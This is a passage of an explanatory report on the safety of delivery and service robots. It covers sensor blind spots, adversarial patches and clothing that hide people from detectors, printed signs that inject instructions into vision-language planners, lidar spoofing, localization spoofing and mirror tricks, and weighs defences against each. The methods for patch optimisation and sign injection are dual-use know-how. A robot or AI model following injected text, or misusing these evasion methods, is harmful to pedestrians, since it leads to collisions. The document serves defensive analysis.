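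Warehouses reduce this risk by training staff, marking lanes and slowing vehicles at blind corners, but a shop cannot train its customers. ANSI describes R15.08 as guidance mainly for structured or semi-structured workplaces where people have been taught to interact with the robots safely. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* notes that industrial standards apply to healthy, briefed adults of working age, while public spaces contain children and older people who may neither know the risk nor be able to avoid it. Safety experts had to adapt industrial test procedures for the paper's trials in a park, an underpass and a library.

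A two-year-old lying flat on a shop floor is less than 20 cm high, so a scanner at the maximum height may pass over the child. A lower scanning plane would help, but the vehicle would also stop more often at door sills and on uneven floors.

Hospitals also have overbed tables and drips on wheeled stands. A lidar that scans a single plane misses the wide top of an overbed table, as it does any other tabletop. A drip's pole is about 2.5 cm thick, and IEC 61496-3 applies to scanners whose smallest detectable object is at least 3 cm, so a scanner may detect the pole but can meet the standard without doing so. The patient attached to the drip may be far enough to one side that the robot's path looks clear apart from the pole.

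A collision in 2016 shows how hard it is to judge detection when the person is small and moving. A security robot made by Knightscope and weighing about 136 kg knocked over a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. His family said it hit him and ran over his foot. Knightscope said the robot had swerved to avoid him and he had run backwards into it, which would mean that the robot detected him but could not prevent the contact.

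### Light, floors and escalators

Indoor cameras work under fairly steady light, without rain, fog or headlights, and a robot that stays in one building can learn its furniture and lighting. Learned detectors should therefore be more reliable indoors than on the street. Daylight still causes problems near windows and loading doors, where MiR warns that strong direct light can make both its scanners and its cameras detect obstacles that aren't there.

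A shiny floor has little effect on a horizontal scanner because the beams run parallel to it. But if the vehicle tilts forward by 4 degrees at the top of a ramp, beams from a height of 20 cm reach a level floor less than 3 m ahead. A dull floor may then trigger a false stop, while a polished one may reflect the light away. Depth cameras always point down at the floor, so shiny surfaces affect them more. A polished tile can reflect their infrared light away and leave a hole in the depth image, or mirror a shelf so that it appears to stand below the floor. The robot may mistake either for a drop, as it may a puddle outdoors.

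Glass doors pose a further problem because they move. If a door was open during the survey, the stored map may show an opening there, and the scanner may not detect the glass when the door is closed. Hotels and hospitals can connect the robot to an automatic door so that it waits for a signal before driving through. The robot then doesn't need to detect the glass, as long as the signal matches the door's actual position.

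Escalators are more dangerous for robots than stairs because the first two or three steps of a descending escalator are level with the floor for about a metre. A robot may not detect a drop until its wheels are already on these steps, and braking then no longer helps because the steps carry it forward at about half a metre per second. In December 2020, a guide robot in a shopping mall in Fuzhou, China, fell down an escalator and knocked over people riding below it. It is impossible to tell from footage of the fall whether the robot missed the edge, lost track of its position or moved onto the escalator for another reason. Bollards with gaps narrower than the robot would stop it in all three cases and still let people walk through.

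## Can a printed pattern hide a person or an obstacle from a robot's camera?

A printed pattern can make an object detector miss the person wearing it. Researchers have done this with patterns on a sheet of paper, a square of cardboard and a full set of clothes, mostly at short range and against detectors they could study beforehand.

### How an adversarial patch is made

The attacker first chooses a target model, which is an object detector such as a version of YOLO running on the attacker's own computer. For every picture, the detector proposes many overlapping rectangles. The software discards those below the confidence threshold and, where several of the rest overlap heavily, keeps only the most confident one. If every rectangle around a person falls below the threshold, that person is missing from the output. The attacker therefore searches for the pattern that gives the lowest

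average, over many pictures and viewing conditions, of the highest "person" confidence in each picture.

The pattern starts as random noise. Software pastes it onto the people in a collection of photographs, runs the detector and calculates how much the confidence would change if one pixel of the pattern became slightly brighter. These slopes, one for each colour of each pixel, form the gradient. The software then changes every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the confidence:

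new pixel value = old pixel value − step size × slope.

It repeats this many times. Developers train detectors by the same procedure, except that they adjust the network and leave the pictures alone.

A pattern tuned to a single photograph would stop working as soon as the person turned or the light changed. The software therefore rotates, resizes, brightens or dims the pattern at random in each round, so that only features that work under most conditions remain. It also penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce and sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels.

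Distance is harder to allow for. For a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a sheet of A4 paper is 147 pixels wide at 1 m, 37 at 4 m and 15 at 10 m, and detail finer than a pixel blends into an average colour. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) reduce this loss by building the pattern from larger areas of uniform colour.

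Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé used this method in 2019 to hide a person who held a printed square of cardboard in front of their body. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits them with the first printable patch against person detectors, but *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) also lists an "invisible cloak" from 2018. The survey lists eleven attacks on person detection with ordinary cameras, eight of which use clothing, and five more against infrared cameras.

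Later designs do more than lower the detector's confidence. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) also try to push the detector's rectangles away from the person and make them eliminate one another when the software removes duplicates, because a detector can recover in several ways. For example, if only the best rectangle loses confidence, a second one around the person's legs may survive, and a robot would still stop for it.

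### Attackers who know the detector and attackers who do not

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can calculate directly how small changes to the pattern affect its output, which is called a white-box attack. An attacker without a copy must use a black-box attack. One method is to send the detector many trial pictures and observe its output, but a passer-by has no access to a delivery robot's detections. The more realistic method is to compute the pattern on a substitute detector and rely on the robot's detector having the same weakness.

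The table shows results from *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) for a patch computed on YOLOv2 and pasted digitally onto people in pictures that were not used to make it. An attack succeeds in a picture if at least one person has no rectangle touching them. The last column gives the result for a square of random noise.

| Detector | Computed patch | Random noise |
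|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (known to the attacker) | 71.3% | 16.4% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 55.5% | 20.8% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 50.5% | 23.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 50.2% | 17.0% |
| SSD | 49.5% | 18.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.5% | 23.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 35.7% | 22.1% |
| YOLOv4 | 31.2% | 18.2% |

The noise hides some people because any square covers part of the person, and because detectors easily miss people who are small in the picture. The difference between the columns is therefore a fair measure of the pattern's own effect. It is 55 percentage points for the known detector but only 13 or 14 for YOLOv4 and YOLOv5.

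Larger networks are harder to fool with a patch. Bagley and colleagues also computed a patch on YOLOv2 and tried it on five sizes of YOLOv5. Average precision, which they set at 100% for pictures without a patch, fell to 27% for the smallest version and 78% for the largest. Random noise alone lowered it to 92% and 88%, so the pattern itself accounted for only about 10 points of the largest version's drop. Light robots are therefore more vulnerable, since they tend to need small detectors because their computing power and battery are limited.

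These patches existed only as digital images. When Bagley and colleagues tested patches on unfamiliar detectors in the laboratory, the results "were not good enough to be reported". Yan and colleagues are more optimistic that patches can transfer between detectors. They found average precision below 45% for every pair of detectors they tried, but those figures also come from digital images, so the laboratory result is the better guide to how a printed patch would perform on a street.

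Tests of the traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, also found that published attacks generalised poorly. The tests involved signs rather than people, but sidewalk robots, like these cars, run commercial software that outsiders cannot inspect.

Keeping a robot's detection model secret protects it less if the maker adapted a public model, because the adapted version may keep many of the original's weaknesses. KTH's research robot and Tushe and Farooq's pedestrian detector both used versions of YOLO, which anyone can download. Newer versions can be vulnerable too, as a patch that Yan and colleagues computed using YOLOv9 reduced that detector's average precision to 7%.

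### Does the pattern work before the robot would brake?

A robot travelling at 5 mph needs about 2.4 m to stop, given the delay and brakes assumed earlier. To cause a collision, a pattern has to hide a person at that distance or farther, unless the robot's software releases the brakes when the detection disappears. Otherwise, a pattern that works only within the last metre comes too late, because the robot is already braking.

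Cao and colleagues tested whether a printed patch could hide a person from a phone camera inside a car. The person stood still with an A4 sheet on their chest, facing the car as it drove toward them at about 7 km/h. When the sheet was blank, the YOLOv4-tiny detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9. When the sheet showed the new patch, the detector missed them continuously for 2.3 seconds, from about 4 m away until the car reached them. The best of three earlier patches, the 2019 design, hid the person for at most 0.4 seconds, in which the car covered 80 cm. The other two hid the person for 0.3 and 0.17 seconds. Only the new patch could have hidden someone throughout a robot's stopping distance.

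Whether a robot would hit that person depends on its memory of earlier images. The person became hidden only at about 4 m, so an approaching robot would normally have detected them earlier. At 5 mph, it then has 0.7 seconds before it must start to brake. Software that treats each image separately would drive on. Tracking software like the hospital robot's, described earlier, keeps predicting a person's position after losing sight of them. It would stop the robot if it did this for a little over two seconds. The prediction is easy if the person stands still, but harder if they step into the robot's path after disappearing.

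Cao and colleagues tested only at close range because they consider successful attacks at longer distances unlikely to cause serious danger. For a car at normal speed, however, the longer distances are the dangerous ones. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 28 m to stop, so a patch that works only below 4 m does not affect whether it can stop in time. A short-range patch therefore threatens a slow robot more than a fast car, because the robot would normally brake at a distance where its camera can resolve the pattern.

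A printed patch can still hide a person from a robot's low camera. If the camera is 0.6 m above the ground and covers 30 degrees above the horizontal, a patch on an adult's chest stays in the picture until the robot is about 1.2 m away. The detector may then recognise the legs, but a robot at 5 mph would travel almost all of the remaining 1.2 m before its brakes engaged.

Yan and colleagues tested a 24 cm square patch on volunteers in offices and corridors, the kind of place where service robots work. They ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles. The patch worked better at 1 and 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, and better when the person faced the camera than when they stood 30 degrees to one side. The researchers call 1.5 m long range and did not test beyond it. A robot at 5 mph would have to start braking before it came that close, so these trials cannot show whether it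 would hit anyone. They are more relevant to slower robots. With the same delay and brakes, an indoor robot moving at 1 metre per second needs only 0.75 m to stop, so the distances where the patch worked best, 1 to 1.5 m, are just before it would have to brake.

Clothes work from farther away because the pattern covers far more of the body. Zhang and colleagues designed a shirt and trousers by rendering a 3D model of a person from many angles, shifting the pattern slightly in each round to allow for tailoring errors and different body shapes. Two people then wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The attack succeeded against an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96% of frames. When the wearers walked toward the camera and away from it, the success rate stayed high at every distance tested, including beyond 6 m. These clothes could hide a person who is still too far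 away for a robot at 5 mph to need to brake, so its tracking software would have few or no earlier detections to use.

### How far to trust the success rates

The physical tests are small. Cao and colleagues report a single duration for each patch, with one pedestrian in one pose, and different lighting or a different camera angle could have changed it. Even if a patch had worked in all 20 of Yan and colleagues' trials at one setting, its true failure rate could still be about 14%. The clothing percentages are based on 128 frames, but these show only two wearers, aged 22 to 28 and between 178 and 188 cm tall, and frames from the same video are too similar to count as separate trials.

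Bagley and colleagues made the most systematic comparison and found the weakest effects. To keep pose and position constant, they put a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs and displayed one patch after another, at distances from 2 to 9 m and from several angles. The effect generally weakened with distance but was erratic, with sudden jumps that the researchers attribute to lighting and to losses in the camera. In further trials with real people who turned and moved about, their patch and the 2019 patch failed in most cases. Pedestrians move this way too, so these trials represent a sidewalk better than tests on a volunteer standing still.

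An attack's reported success rate also depends on how the study defines success. Most studies count an attack as successful if no rectangle overlaps the person by at least half. Cao and colleagues object that a detector may still draw a rectangle around the upper body, or several small ones, and that a vehicle would stop for any of these. One earlier patch lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 100% to 32%. It succeeded for 52% of people by the usual definition, but in 36% of pictures by Cao and colleagues' definition, which requires that no rectangle touch the person. Even that figure can overstate the chance of hiding a single pedestrian, because a picture of ten people counts as a success if one of them disappears.

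The 96% for the clothes uses the usual definition, which counts a badly placed rectangle as a missed detection. Some of those frames may contain one that would still have stopped a robot, so the share in which the detector missed the wearer entirely could be lower.

Another weakness is that the target models are old. The A4 result comes from YOLOv4-tiny, a reduced version of a 2020 detector, and Bagley and colleagues made their patches for the even older YOLOv2. Such models remain relevant if a company runs them on cheap hardware, but a test on YOLOv4-tiny does not show how a current commercial detector would perform.

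These tests used cameras in a car, an office or a laboratory, not on a commercial delivery robot. The researchers scored the detector's output without connecting it to a planner or brakes. The experiments therefore show that a detector can miss a person in every frame of an approach, but not that a robot on sale today would run into that person.

### Who would use it, and would it work on an obstacle?

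A person who uses a patch or printed shirt to hide from a robot risks being hit by it, which limits the motives for such an attack. Someone might do it to stage an accident and claim damages. Others might wear such clothing to avoid surveillance cameras, the purpose of the 2019 patch, and unintentionally hide from a passing robot's detector too.

Patterns on objects differ from patterns on people because the attacker can leave them in place and walk away. Cao and colleagues say that an attacker could target vehicles or stop signs by changing only the category whose confidence the software lowers. A pattern stuck to a parked scooter might then keep a detector from recognising the scooter. They did not measure this, and the physical tests described above all concern people.

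Lidar also makes an obstacle harder to hide, because the lidar map still marks the scooter's space as occupied. Depth estimates from a single camera, however, can be vulnerable too. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention published attacks on depth networks, the kind of software that Tushe and Farooq's system relies on.

### Printed words

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, a neural network that processes pictures and text together and can answer questions about a scene. In *SoK*, a review of such robots, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that the model typically does the planning, while a conventional detector such as YOLO may still handle perception. This creates a different weakness, because a model that can interpret a road sign can also treat a sentence on a piece of cardboard as an instruction.

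*CHAI* (2025) tested signs meant to change the decisions of three systems: one that chose an emergency landing place for a drone, one that made driving decisions and one that tracked objects. The researchers searched a dictionary for wording that would change the model's decision, then optimised the sign's appearance. The highest success rate was 93%. Printed signs also worked on a robotic vehicle under real conditions.

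Such a sign can be dangerous without hiding anything, because the planner can follow its instruction to go ahead even when the detector has correctly found a pedestrian. A separate emergency brake would limit the damage if it responds directly to the sensors and the language model cannot override it. Serve's robots have a brake that overrides even a human supervisor, and it would make sense for a brake to override the language model in the same way.

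Filtering all text from the pictures would block the attack but also remove information the robot needs. *CHAI* gives the example of road workers directing traffic with handheld signs, which self-driving cars already handle with difficulty. Requiring proof of who wrote a sign is impractical on an ordinary street. The researchers conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction suits its situation and task. That is sensible but hard to guarantee, because the judgement may come from the same model that the sign has misled.

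The attack does not apply to a robot whose software only draws rectangles around people and plans a path between them, because that software processes a printed sentence only as a visual pattern. The risk will grow if delivery companies give language models more control over driving.

### Removing the patch

One defence is to find the patch in the picture and cover it before the detector runs. PAD does this by replacing suspicious areas with black pixels. NAPGuard is a detector trained to locate patches. Cao and colleagues found that both worked well on INRIA, a collection of ordinary photographs of people, but poorly on pictures taken from cars, where people and patches are smaller.

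PAD reduced the attack's success rate from 23% to 18% on INRIA, but on KITTI, a collection of driving pictures, the rate rose from 38% to 51% after PAD processed the images. PAD often failed to find the patch and sometimes blacked out buildings behind the pedestrian instead. NAPGuard's average precision at locating patches fell from 99% on INRIA to between 43% and 58% on the driving pictures.

A robot's camera is closer to people than most driving cameras are, so the robot might do better than these results. But a program that blacks out suspected patches can also make the robot miss people when nobody is attacking, because it may mistake a patterned scarf or a striped jacket for a patch and remove part of a real person from the picture. A developer would therefore have to test the program on ordinary pedestrians as thoroughly as on attackers.

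Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences against two sets of clothes. They designed the first set to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN detector, and the second to fool three versions of it at once: one with no defence, one with adversarial training, and one with FNC, which limits unusually strong signals inside the network. The table shows how often each set succeeded in the physical test.

| Defence | How it works | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for three versions |
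|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | trains the detector on altered pictures | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | masks areas with unusually busy detail | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF | adds a protective frame around the picture | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | smooths sharp changes in colour | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | finds areas of busy detail and paints over them | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | limits unusual signals in suspicious areas | 92.2% | 94.5% |
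| SAC and NAPGuard | search for patches | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | limits unusually strong signals everywhere | 95.3% | 98.4% |

SAC and NAPGuard had no effect, presumably because a patterned shirt and trousers do not look like the patches they were built to detect. Three defences worked fairly well against the first set of clothes, but none held up against the second, even though the researchers had designed that set with only two of the nine defences in mind. A defence that works only when the attacker ignores it still has some value against casual attackers who copy a pattern from the internet, but little against someone who prepares for it.

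Patch size also explains part of the failure. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged an ordinary patch by half and adapted it to FNC, the defended detector performed no better than the undefended one. Developers had mostly tuned and tested these defences on small patches of fixed size.

### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training was the strongest of the nine defences. Instead of cleaning the picture, it changes the detector. The developer looks for the network weights that minimise

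average over pictures of (the largest error that an allowed alteration can cause).

In each round of adversarial training, software alters the training pictures to cause as many errors as possible, then adjusts the network to detect the objects anyway. The network learns to rely less on the features that make such patterns effective. How well this works depends largely on which alterations the developer allows. The version Zhang and colleagues tested had trained only on faint changes spread across the whole picture, not on bold printed patterns.

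*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its software puts a patch at a random place on some of the objects in a picture, divides the patch into small squares and alters the half of them that affect the detector most. The placement is random because a patch that was always on the chest would reveal where the person was. The software also adds faint noise to the whole picture. The table compares average precision for Faster R-CNN with the 2019 patch and two sets of printed clothes, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The attacker knows the defence in each case.

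| Training | No attack | 2019 patch | AdvTexture clothes | AdvCaT clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT greatly improves detection under attack and lowers the score on ordinary pictures by less than one percentage point. Training with patches alone is not enough, since a detector trained that way scored below 2% against both sets of clothes. But PBCAT's 60% under attack is still far below its 95% on ordinary pictures, and results vary between detectors. On DN-DETR, a newer type of network, PBCAT reached only 17% against the AdvTexture clothes.

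Nearly all these results come from digital tests. Li and colleagues argue that such tests are enough because printing and changing light weaken an attack, so a defence that works on a computer should work even better on the street. They cite four videos of people in adversarial clothes, in which the PBCAT detector found the wearer in most frames. The argument is plausible for attacks but weaker for defences, because real cameras can interfere with a defence too. Against the second set of clothes, Jedi had the best digital score of the nine defences but came fifth in the physical test. PBCAT was not among those nine, and its results against AdvTexture and AdvCaT do not show that it would withstand clothes designed to defeat several defences at once.

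Adversarial training is practical for a delivery robot because the extra work is done before the robot leaves the factory. The network stays the same size, so it needs no more computing power on the street, whereas PAD has to analyse every picture and is very slow. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude from their review of image classification that no single defence covers all attacks, so a company would still need to test its own detector against patterns designed to fool it. Such testing is especially important for small YOLO models, because Li and colleagues left the YOLO family out of their experiments.

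## Can a laser or a mirror falsify what the sensors report?

To corrupt a lidar's obstacle map, an attacker has to interfere with the light that reaches the lidar. A printed pattern does not change the map. Researchers have corrupted these maps with lasers and ordinary mirrors, mostly to study self-driving cars. They ran several tests at close to walking pace for safety, so those results apply quite directly to delivery robots.

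### Why a lidar accepts foreign light

After firing a pulse, a lidar detects returning light of the same wavelength. It measures when the light arrives and how strong it is, but a basic lidar cannot distinguish its own laser's light from another's. If a pulse from another laser is stronger than the real echo, the lidar uses that pulse to calculate the distance. The echo from a wall 12 m away takes 80 nanoseconds to return. A pulse from another laser that arrives after 20 nanoseconds makes the lidar report a surface 3 m away. The lidar places this false point in the direction it is scanning at that moment, so the pulse's timing determines both the point's direction and its distance.

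An injection attack uses laser pulses to make the lidar report an object that is not there. The attacker detects the lidar's own light to work out where it is scanning, then times each pulse to put a false point in the right place. This requires detailed knowledge of the scan pattern. If the attack works, the robot raises a false alarm and may brake.

A removal attack causes a miss by hiding a real object. With precise timing, an attacker can make the object's points appear far away, or so close that the lidar discards them as below its minimum range. A cruder method, which needs no timing, is to fire pulses so rapidly that one of them nearly always displaces the real echo. The lidar then records random distances, and the object appears as scattered points.

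### What newer lidars stop

For years, researchers tested lidar spoofing attacks mainly on one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested them on nine lidars, including newer models. Earlier teams had injected about 10 to 200 false points. With better optics and electronics, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000, enough to draw a car, a person or text. However, an attacker could realistically produce a chosen shape only on the VLP-16.

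Many newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses, firing each one slightly earlier or later than a regular schedule would, so an attacker cannot predict the firing time. If that time varies by 100 nanoseconds, the false points spread over 15 m instead of forming the wall the attacker intended.

Some lidars also use pulse fingerprinting. They send pulses in pairs, change the gap within each pair from one measurement to the next, and accept only echoes with the matching gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to keep neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another, not to stop attackers.

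| Attack | Timing randomization | Pulse fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Injecting a chosen shape | Scatters the shape | Rejects most false pulses |
| Removal with precise timing | Prevents it | Rejects most false pulses |
| Removal with rapid, untimed pulses | No protection | Weakens it, but very rapid pulses can get through |
| Mirrors | No protection | No protection |

The untimed removal attack was the most important finding for newer sensors. It erased more than 5,000 points from a 10 by 10 m area, enough to hide five cars, and could affect a sector about 80 degrees wide. An older method, which dazzled the lidar with continuous light, had hidden only a metal plate about 40 cm across, and for less than four seconds.

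### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe the most realistic road tests in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at a security symposium in 2025. They built a device that finds a lidar by its infrared light and turns to follow it. They set up the device beside a private test road, with a pedestrian standing 10 m from it and 2 m outside the driving lane. A car with a lidar on its roof then drove toward the device and the pedestrian four times at each of six speeds.

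The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian when the car carried a Livox Horizon, one of the newer lidars. The miss rates in the no-attack column come from the detection rates in normal runs.

| Distance to the pedestrian | No attack | Attack at 10 km/h | Attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 59% | 85% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 83% | 85% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 97% | 96% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 100% |

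At 60 km/h, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away. That is roughly the car's braking distance even if the brakes engage immediately, so a car that detected the pedestrian only then could not stop in time.

Fingerprinting makes removal harder. A foreign pulse can still get through by luck, with

chance of acceptance = tolerated error in the gap ÷ interval between foreign pulses,

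up to a maximum of 100%. If the interval is ten times the tolerated error, about one pulse in ten passes. Firing faster raises the chance but overheats the laser, which then becomes too weak to drown out the real echo. Sato and colleagues got around this by firing only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In stationary tests, this removed at least 96% of the points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high from two lidars with fingerprinting. A third, the Livox Mid-360, did not even require the improved attack, apparently because its check is more lenient.

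The road results against fingerprinting were weaker. At 60 km/h and 20 to 30 m away, the detector missed the pedestrian in 50% of frames during the attack and 51% without it, so the attack made no measurable difference at that distance. It clearly worked from farther away.

In the most relevant test for delivery robots, a driverless vehicle controlled its own brakes using Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car, but during the removal attack it drove into it. The researchers had limited its speed to 5 km/h to avoid damage. In a separate injection test at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a false wall and stayed there while the attack continued. The vehicle's lidar was an older Velodyne model with a predictable scan pattern, so the same result would be harder to get on a robot with a newer sensor.

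### At a sidewalk robot's speed and range

Sato and colleagues list eight earlier demonstrations of lidar spoofing. The target lidar was stationary in five and moved at no more than 5 km/h in two. In the eighth, the attacker kept pace alongside it. None worked from farther than 15 m. The researchers call these conditions impractical for attacking cars, but they are normal for a delivery robot, which moves at walking pace and passes within a few metres of people on the sidewalk.

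An attacker can aim a laser more easily at short range, because an error of one degree moves the beam 1.7 m off target at 100 m but only 9 cm at 5 m. The lidar is also easier to find. In the same researchers' indoor comparison, software using an ordinary camera found the lidar every time at 5 m and never at 10 m.

But short range also reduces the area an attack can erase:

width = 2 × distance × tan(half the angle).

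At 3 m, a sector 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high covers 1.06 m by 84 cm. That is wide enough for a person but too short for most adults, so their head or legs would remain in the point cloud. At 1 m, it covers only 35 by 28 cm. This limit matters mainly for lidars with fingerprinting, because without it the simpler attack covers an 80-degree sector, which is 5 m wide at a distance of 3 m.

A robot's obstacle map may also be harder to fool than a car's object detector. Sato and colleagues found that the attack had to remove about 95% of a pedestrian's points to defeat the detector reliably. At 10 km/h and less than 10 m away, it removed 90%. If a lidar's beams are half a degree apart, an adult 3 m from a low robot returns roughly 1,200 points, and removing 90% would leave about 120. An object detector may miss a person represented by so few points, but a map that marks a cell as occupied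 after a few points would still show an obstacle.

An attempt to hide a pedestrian may also make the robot stop, because some of the random points that replace the pedestrian will appear in front of the robot, where its software cannot freely discard them as noise. But this protection depends on the software. The Autoware vehicle detected obstacles by grouping nearby points, without recognising what they were, and still hit the mock car.

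A removal attack must also last for a whole encounter. In the last 10 m before it reaches a pedestrian, a robot moving at 5 mph records about 34 frames early enough for a detection to let it stop. If frames failed independently, a miss rate of 59% would hide the pedestrian in all 34 frames about once in 60 million encounters, and a miss rate of 96% would do so about once in four. Failures in real frames are correlated, so the true chances are higher, but the comparison shows why the weak results below 10 m matter so much for a slow robot.

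### Giving the robot a false position

Lasers can also disturb localization. Many robots use scan matching, in which software shifts and rotates the latest point cloud until it fits a stored map or earlier scans as closely as possible. Roughly, the software looks for the position that minimises

sum of (distance from each point to the nearest matching surface)².

False points change this sum. If enough of them shift the best fit in the same direction, it gives the wrong position for the robot.

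Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, looked for places where a laser can easily disrupt a robot's estimate of its position. Between buildings, the robot can use surfaces on all sides, so spoiling one sector of the scan changes the estimate little. In an open area, most of the useful surfaces may lie in one direction, and spoiling that sector can cause a much larger error. The average position error was 1.1 m when the researchers placed a simulated device for removing lidar points at random, and 14.1 m when they chose its location using their measure of vulnerability.

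They then attacked a ground vehicle outdoors from up to 50 m away. The table shows the resulting errors for three widely used localization programs.

| Program | Removal attack | Injection attack |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

A robot 60 cm wide in the middle of a 2 m sidewalk has 70 cm to spare on each side. Even the smallest error in the table is about four times that, enough to put the robot in the road if neither its cameras nor its curb detection corrected the error. But the vehicle in the test relied on lidar alone, without inertial sensors or satellite positioning, and the researchers had capped the lidar's range at 50 m to make some parts of the route more vulnerable than others.

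A year later, the same group designed an attack for places where this one did not work. The new method, described in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), injects a false flat wall or corner whose points all shift the position estimate in the same direction. The wall also moves toward and away from the lidar, in steps small enough that the software does not reject it as an error. In simulations along three routes, this caused an error of at least 3 m in 87% of trials, compared with 23% for a stationary curved wall.

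In a physical test, the researchers attacked a rig resembling a mobile robot in an indoor space with many distinctive surfaces. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three localization programs, two of which also use an inertial sensor. The researchers ran each program 100 times on the same recorded data with different random settings, so the percentage rules out luck in the software but does not show how often separate attacks would succeed. No robot steered by the false position, so the test does not show where one would have gone. The rig also used a VLP-16, the lidar most vulnerable to fake shapes chosen by an attacker, and Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that newer sensors may resist the attack.

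A proposed defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the robot's movement as calculated from lidar with its movement as measured by inertial sensors or wheel rotation, neither of which a laser can alter. When the measurements disagree too much, the robot ignores the lidar position, relies on the other sensors and restarts lidar scan matching after the attack. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the spoofing errors. It uses sensors that many robots already have, whereas an earlier defence required the lidar's raw signal, which most commercial sensors don't provide.

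ISD-SLAM has two main weaknesses. Developers have to tune its alarm threshold, which the researchers find difficult for an unfamiliar route, and position errors build up while the robot drives without lidar. A robot whose wheel measurements drift by 2% of the distance travelled is 70 cm off after 35 m, or about 22 seconds at 1.6 metres per second. A robot on a sidewalk can avoid this drift by stopping and calling an operator when the alarm goes off.

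### Mirrors placed on purpose

People can also deliberately create the kind of reflections that confuse robots in shops and lobbies. In tests reported in *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025), a 60 by 40 cm mirror hid a traffic cone 4 m in front of a stationary car. The cone vanished from the point cloud at all four mirror angles tested, with two runs of ten seconds each.

An upright mirror can hide an object from a lidar because it reflects the ground in front of it. The lidar places the reflected points behind the mirror at ground level, where they look like more road, so Autoware's map showed free space. The mirror has to stand between the lidar and the object, so a vehicle that drove by this map would hit the mirror first.

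The car's lidar was 2.2 m above the ground, so a low robot would get a different reflection. In a tall mirror facing it squarely, the robot would detect its own reflection at twice the mirror's distance. If it braked only once the reflection was within its 2.4 m stopping distance, it would be 1.2 m from the mirror and would hit it at almost full speed. It might brake earlier if its software allowed for the reflection's rapid approach. One beam would also return directly from the mirror, producing the kind of bright spot that TOPGN uses to find glass.

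Yahia and colleagues also used mirrors to create false obstacles. They angled small mirror tiles, costing about $60 in total, so that an approaching car's lidar detected a reflection of the car's own side in its path. Even two tiles caused part of the map to be marked as occupied. Autoware labelled the false obstacle a car with 65% confidence when there were four tiles and 74% when there were six. The car was driving itself at 8 km/h, about the top speed of Coco's robots, and stopped for the false obstacle.

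For a delivery robot, such a stop would matter mainly on a crosswalk. Mirrors require no electronics and little knowledge of the sensor, and they can stay in place after the attacker has left. Timing randomization and fingerprinting do not help against them, because every pulse that returns is the lidar's own.

A thermal camera can reveal the mirror trick. In the researchers' thermal images, the mirror that hid the cone appeared as a cool rectangle on warmer asphalt, and the phantom car had no heat of its own. The method works less well in hot weather, when temperature differences shrink, or when rain or dirt covers the lens. A small or distant mirror may also not show up in the low-resolution image.

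In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) propose a software defence based on the geometry of reflections. Their program looks for flat, bright surfaces that could be mirrors, then for objects that seem to lie behind them. A mirror is opaque, so the lidar cannot have measured anything behind it directly. The points that make up a reflected, or phantom, object are also dimmer than real points at the same distance because the light has bounced off the mirror twice. If the evidence persists over several scans, the program deletes the phantom and leaves the rest of the point cloud for the robot to use.

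On nine recordings of the mirror attack, the defence removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the 22.9 million other points. In simulated tests of complete driving, an undefended car stopped for the phantom and was hit by another car. With the defence running, neither happened in any drive with the original attack.

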